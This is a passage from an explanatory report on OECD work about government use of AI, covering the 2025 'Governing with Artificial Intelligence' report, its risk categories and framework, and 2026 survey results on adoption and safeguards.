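The data ethics principles deal with AI mainly through the data it uses, while the OECD's 2024 policy paper *Governing with Artificial Intelligence: Are governments ready?* covers AI itself. The OECD argues that AI can make governments more productive, responsive and accountable, provided they manage its risks and create the right conditions for it, and encourages them to start with uses that offer large benefits at low risk. The paper includes a preliminary version of the framework that the OECD completed a year later.

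The OECD published the paper on 13 June 2024 in its Artificial Intelligence Papers series, whereas OPSI's primer had come out in a series on public governance. Also in 2024, the OECD and UNESCO produced a toolkit on AI in the public sector for the G7. The OECD has since drawn on the toolkit for advice about testing systems and training staff.

### The 2025 report and its authors

The 2024 paper concluded that someone needed to collect and analyse governments' uses of AI systematically. The OECD attempted this in a much longer report with the same main title, *Governing with Artificial Intelligence: The State of Play and Way Forward in Core Government Functions* (2025). The OECD's Public Governance Committee approved the report on 5 September 2025, according to *OECD publishes new report on governing with artificial intelligence in government*, a notice from the digital policy project CADE.

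GOV prepared the report, and the acknowledgements name Jamie Berryhill, Barbara Ubaldi and Ricardo Zapata as project managers. Berryhill, who had moved from OPSI to OECD.AI, is listed as a member of GOV's INDIGO division. He and Zapata drafted the first three chapters, while OECD specialists in tax, procurement, justice and other fields wrote about their own subjects. Ten people from the Science, Technology and Innovation Directorate reviewed the report. Delegates to the Digital Policy Committee, which was behind the AI Principles, commented on it, but a different committee approved it.

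The acknowledgements don't list OPSI as a unit, although INDIGO had been its parent division. OPSI's visible contribution was its collection of AI innovations, which served as evidence.

### Two hundred examples from eleven functions

The authors analysed 200 use cases, each of them one particular application of AI by a public body. The cases cover eleven functions of government:

- tax administration, public financial management and regulation
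- civil service management, procurement, anti-corruption work, policy evaluation and civic participation
- public services, law enforcement and disaster management, and justice

The cases came from desk research, discussions with officials, and the collections of OPSI and OECD.AI. Most were in public services, civic participation and justice, and relatively few were in policy evaluation, tax administration and civil service management. Across the functions, agencies used AI most often to deliver services and run internal operations, and less often for oversight or policymaking.

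The OECD warns that these findings do not generalise to all government AI, and the warning matters most for the ranking of functions. OPSI's collection included a worldwide call in 2024 for innovations in public services, which would naturally bring in examples from that area. E-Leaders delegates suggested that tax officials may have used their systems for so long that they no longer think of them as AI worth reporting. The OECD found similar patterns in a European database of nearly 1,500 cases and a Latin American one of about 700. This offers some reassurance, but the European database is also a selection of cases and may share the same bias.

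The prominence of justice fits poorly with the OECD's advice to begin with low-risk uses, since mistakes in court cases or police work can do serious harm. The OECD explains that courts have large backlogs, small budgets and well-structured data. Global Government Forum used the advice as the headline of its news report, *OECD urges governments to take ‘high-benefit, low-risk’ approach to AI* (2025), which dates the publication to 18 September.

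### What governments want from AI

The OECD sorted the cases by intended benefit, and many cases had more than one:

- 57% aim to automate, streamline or tailor processes and services. Sweden's employment service, for instance, predicts jobseekers' chances of finding work and adjusts its support accordingly.
- 45% aim to improve decisions or forecasts. The Canadian province of Alberta predicts where wildfires are likely, so that crews and equipment can be in place beforehand.
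- 30% aim to strengthen accountability or detect irregularities, as when Portugal's Court of Audit looks for the riskiest public contracts.
- 4% let people outside government use its AI for their own purposes.

Only 9% of the cases automate mundane tasks, compared with 31% that help with analysis. The OECD suggests that governments may be moving on to more complex work or neglecting easy savings. The way the cases were selected may also explain the gap, because officials are unlikely to enter an invoice-processing tool in a call for innovations.

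The 4% amounts to about eight cases. One is a Greek online library of more than 50,000 academic publications, and another is a chatbot in Jakarta that asks residents to report floods and puts the reports on a public map. The OECD considers the low share a potential gap and concedes that even its chosen examples benefit outsiders in a "somewhat tangential way". Such uses may be more common in farming or education, which the report did not cover.

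### Five kinds of risk

The authors judged that every one of the 200 cases could cause problems if an agency designed or used it badly. They distinguish five kinds of risk and counted the cases for four of them:

- Operational risks (93% of cases) include technical failures, false output, cyberattacks and excessive reliance on the system. Australia's Robodebt scheme issued 470,000 incorrect debt notices without human verification.
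- Ethical risks (56%) are threats to rights such as privacy and equal treatment. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a biased system wrongly accused 26,000 families of fraud.
- Risks of public resistance (50%) arise when people distrust the government's use of AI, sometimes because of earlier failures.
- Risks of exclusion (38%) affect people who lack the technology or skills to use a digital service.
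- Risks of inaction are the benefits a government forgoes by moving slowly, and a widening gap between its abilities and those of companies.

The percentages are analysts' judgements of what could go wrong and do not measure how often problems occurred. The OECD believes that ethical risks are present in the large majority of AI uses, well above its own figure of 56%. It also concedes in a note that Robodebt, its main example of an operational failure, was arguably not AI but a simpler automated system that averaged people's incomes.

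The risk of inaction is the most debatable item. The OECD argues that governments that wait for every uncertainty to be resolved will have to accept technology shaped by others, and may never catch up. Officials with no experience of AI may also find it harder to regulate. These are reasonable concerns, and a slow, error-prone manual service harms people too. But the size of the risk depends on how well AI would have worked, and the OECD quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, on the "surprising lack of evidence" about the effectiveness of AI tools. Without that evidence, a minister cannot tell whether delaying a project lost benefits or avoided harm. The OECD still advises, as the primer did, that officials define the problem first and be willing to solve it without AI.

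### Estimates and measured results

The best-known estimate in the 2025 report comes from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. It calculated that AI could automate 84% of repetitive public service transactions in the United Kingdom and save 1,200 person-years of work annually. The study's title mentions 143 million transactions, so the saving is about one minute per transaction. That is plausible, but the study estimates potential savings and does not show that any department has achieved them.

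Results from working systems are less common and vary in quality. The OECD reports that prosecutors in Buenos Aires cut the time needed to draft a ruling from an hour to ten minutes. In its 2026 survey report, the OECD says that officials in Korea prepare procurement documents 70% faster with AI. It also reports that Brazil's Alice system, which checks public purchases for fraud and errors, reviewed nearly 191,000 purchases in 2023 and triggered 203 audits. The time needed to process an audit fell from 400 days to eight.

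These are large effects, but the survey report's short accounts of the Korean and Brazilian systems mention neither a comparison group nor an independent evaluation. In a broader trial, more than 7,700 public servants in over 60 Australian agencies tested Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, for six months. They generally thought it helped them summarise documents and write first drafts, but results varied and the improvements were self-reported.

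### The Framework for Trustworthy AI in Government

The OECD sets out its advice in the Framework for Trustworthy AI in Government, which has three pillars.

The seven enablers, or conditions for adoption, are governance, data, digital infrastructure, skills, investment, procurement, and partnerships with outside organisations. Under skills, for example, a government should work out separately what general staff, leaders, digital professionals and AI specialists need to know. Governance includes allowing room for experiments, with success defined in advance. Spain's programme for such experiments identified 300 possible uses of generative AI and selected 20 for trials. The successful ones are to become services for the whole administration.

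Guardrails are the controls on the use of AI, including laws, non-binding guidance, transparency, risk management, audits, and bodies that oversee or advise on AI. Engagement means involving citizens, civil servants and service users, and working with other countries.

According to the OECD, the Framework can help governments align their actions with the AI Principles, which 48 countries and the European Union had adhered to by the time of the report. The table pairs each Principle with the task closest to it in content.

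| OECD AI Principle | Closest task in the Framework |
|---|---|
| Inclusive growth and well-being | Involve citizens and users when designing services |
| Human rights, fairness and privacy | Use representative data and protect personal information |
| Transparency and explainability | Disclose how agencies use algorithms |
| Robustness, security and safety | Test systems in controlled settings and assess their risks |
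| Accountability | Give named institutions clear duties; audit systems |
| Invest in AI research | Fund AI projects within government |
| Foster data and infrastructure | Improve government data and computing capacity |
| Set policies that support trustworthy AI | Adopt a strategy, guidance and procurement rules for agencies |
| Build skills | Train officials and recruit specialists |
| Co-operate internationally | Work with other governments on public-sector AI |

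The Framework's main advance on the AI Recommendation is in the lower half of the table. Under the Framework, governments apply the Recommendation's policy advice for the wider economy to their own administrations. For example, a duty to equip the population with AI skills becomes a plan to train civil servants.

Governments still choose which of the Framework's measures to adopt, however. The OECD advises them to pick those that suit their circumstances, introduce them gradually and match controls to the risk of each use. This is sensible for countries with very different resources, but it makes failure hard to identify, since an agency with few controls can argue that its uses carry little risk. A United States policy of April 2025, which the OECD describes in the same report, is more specific. It lists 15 categories of AI use that federal agencies must presume to be "high-impact". Agencies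 have to test high-impact systems, assess their effects, monitor them and offer appeals, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive some of these requirements.

### What governments reported in 2026

The AI chapter of the *Digital Government Outlook 2026* follows the Framework's three pillars and provides the best available figures on whether governments put them into practice. The OECD found that 35 of the 36 member countries surveyed used AI in at least one area of government. The results for questions that were also in the 2023 survey were as follows.

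| Central governments that | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI in internal processes | 23 of 33 (70%) | 31 of 36 (86%) |
| Use AI in public services | 22 of 33 (67%) | 27 of 36 (75%) |
| Use AI in policymaking | 11 of 33 (33%) | 13 of 36 (36%) |
| Have an oversight or advisory body for AI | 24 of 33 (73%) | 30 of 36 (83%) |
| Have a transparency standard or an open algorithm register | 7 of 33 (21%) | 11 of 36 (31%) |

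Three countries were missing from the earlier survey, so their addition could account for up to three countries in each increase. The rise in internal use is larger than that, but the rise in policymaking, from 11 countries to 13, may be due entirely to the additional respondents.

Controls are much less common than use:

- 14 countries (39%) require a risk assessment before deployment.
- 12 (33%) have internal committees that review AI use.
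- 11 (31%) audit systems after deployment.
- 6 (17%) have an open register of the algorithms that government uses.

At least 21 countries therefore use AI in government without requiring a risk assessment first. All 36 have some kind of guardrail, but non-binding guidelines and general data protection law count as guardrails. The 30 countries with an oversight or advisory body mostly use it to write guidance, and far fewer of these bodies audit systems or enforce rules.

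Having a strategy is also not a reliable sign that a government controls its use of AI. All but three of the 36 countries had a strategy for AI in government during the survey period, far more than OPSI counted in 2019. Canada was one of the three exceptions, yet it had compulsory impact assessments, an open register and a compulsory central list of AI uses. Few of the countries with strategies had all three.

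Only 10 countries in the survey (28%) had measured the impact of any AI use case, financial or otherwise, but half said they based decisions to adopt AI on evidence of potential efficiency or savings. At least eight countries therefore relied on such evidence without having measured any impact themselves. They may have used good studies from elsewhere, but the OECD questions how robust the evidence is.

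The people affected have little part in the process after the planning stage. Of the 33 countries with a strategy, 30 consulted academics while writing it and 29 consulted established companies, but only nine tried to reach under-represented groups such as young people or indigenous communities. Once projects were under way, 15 of the 36 countries involved service users, and eight had ways for citizens to give feedback or complain. People may still be able to use ordinary administrative appeals, but eight is a small number given that the AI Principles call for people harmed by a system to be able to challenge its output.

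Generative AI has spread quickly in government. In 2025 the OECD found little use of it in most functions, and it made up only 61 of 1,343 cases in the European database. In the 2026 survey, 64% of countries used it for at least one purpose, most often to help staff draft, search or summarise. Three quarters had ethical guidelines for these tools, but only seven countries had an accountability framework for misuse or errors. Some officials use the tools through personal accounts without permission, which such rules may not cover.

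### Limits of the survey

As with the figures on data ethics, governments supplied the answers themselves, and Germany and the United States are missing. The data cover 2023 and 2024, so they were at least 17 months old when the OECD published them in June 2026. Several governments have acted since. In late 2025, for example, Australia made impact assessments compulsory for certain uses. Most provisions of the European Union's AI Act did not yet apply during the survey period, and the OECD expects scores to rise as those provisions take effect.

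A more basic problem is that most questions cover only whether something exists. The Dutch register lists more than 1,300 algorithms and the British one has 131 records, but each counts as one open register. Similarly, a government with one chatbot and a government with dozens of AI systems both count as using AI in public services.

The AI component of the Digital Government Index has the same weakness. Scores also rise with how widely a government uses AI, so a country can improve its score by introducing AI in another area, whether or not the new system helps anyone. France has every item the component measures, which shows that it has built the institutions but not how well they work.

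There is little evidence that the AI Principles caused any of this. The OECD describes national strategies and guardrails as in line with the Principles. It also writes that countries outside the European Union often adapt the Principles through government-wide directives, but it cites only a Peruvian source for this.

### The OECD.AI pages and the planned guide

The findings of the 2025 report also appear on OECD.AI, so GOV's practical advice is now on the same site as the Principles. The site's overview of "AI in Government" presents the 200 cases, the five kinds of risk and the three pillars of the Framework, and further pages cover particular functions of government.

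In the 2025 report, the OECD promised to add a "living global repository" of initiatives and case studies to OECD.AI within months. By June 2026 it was referring readers to the OECD.AI Policy Navigator for more examples of government AI. The Navigator may be the promised repository or part of it. The OECD was then still preparing its guide to measuring the impact of AI in government. It intends the guide to help project teams judge their own systems and to help governments use the results when deciding which projects to expand.
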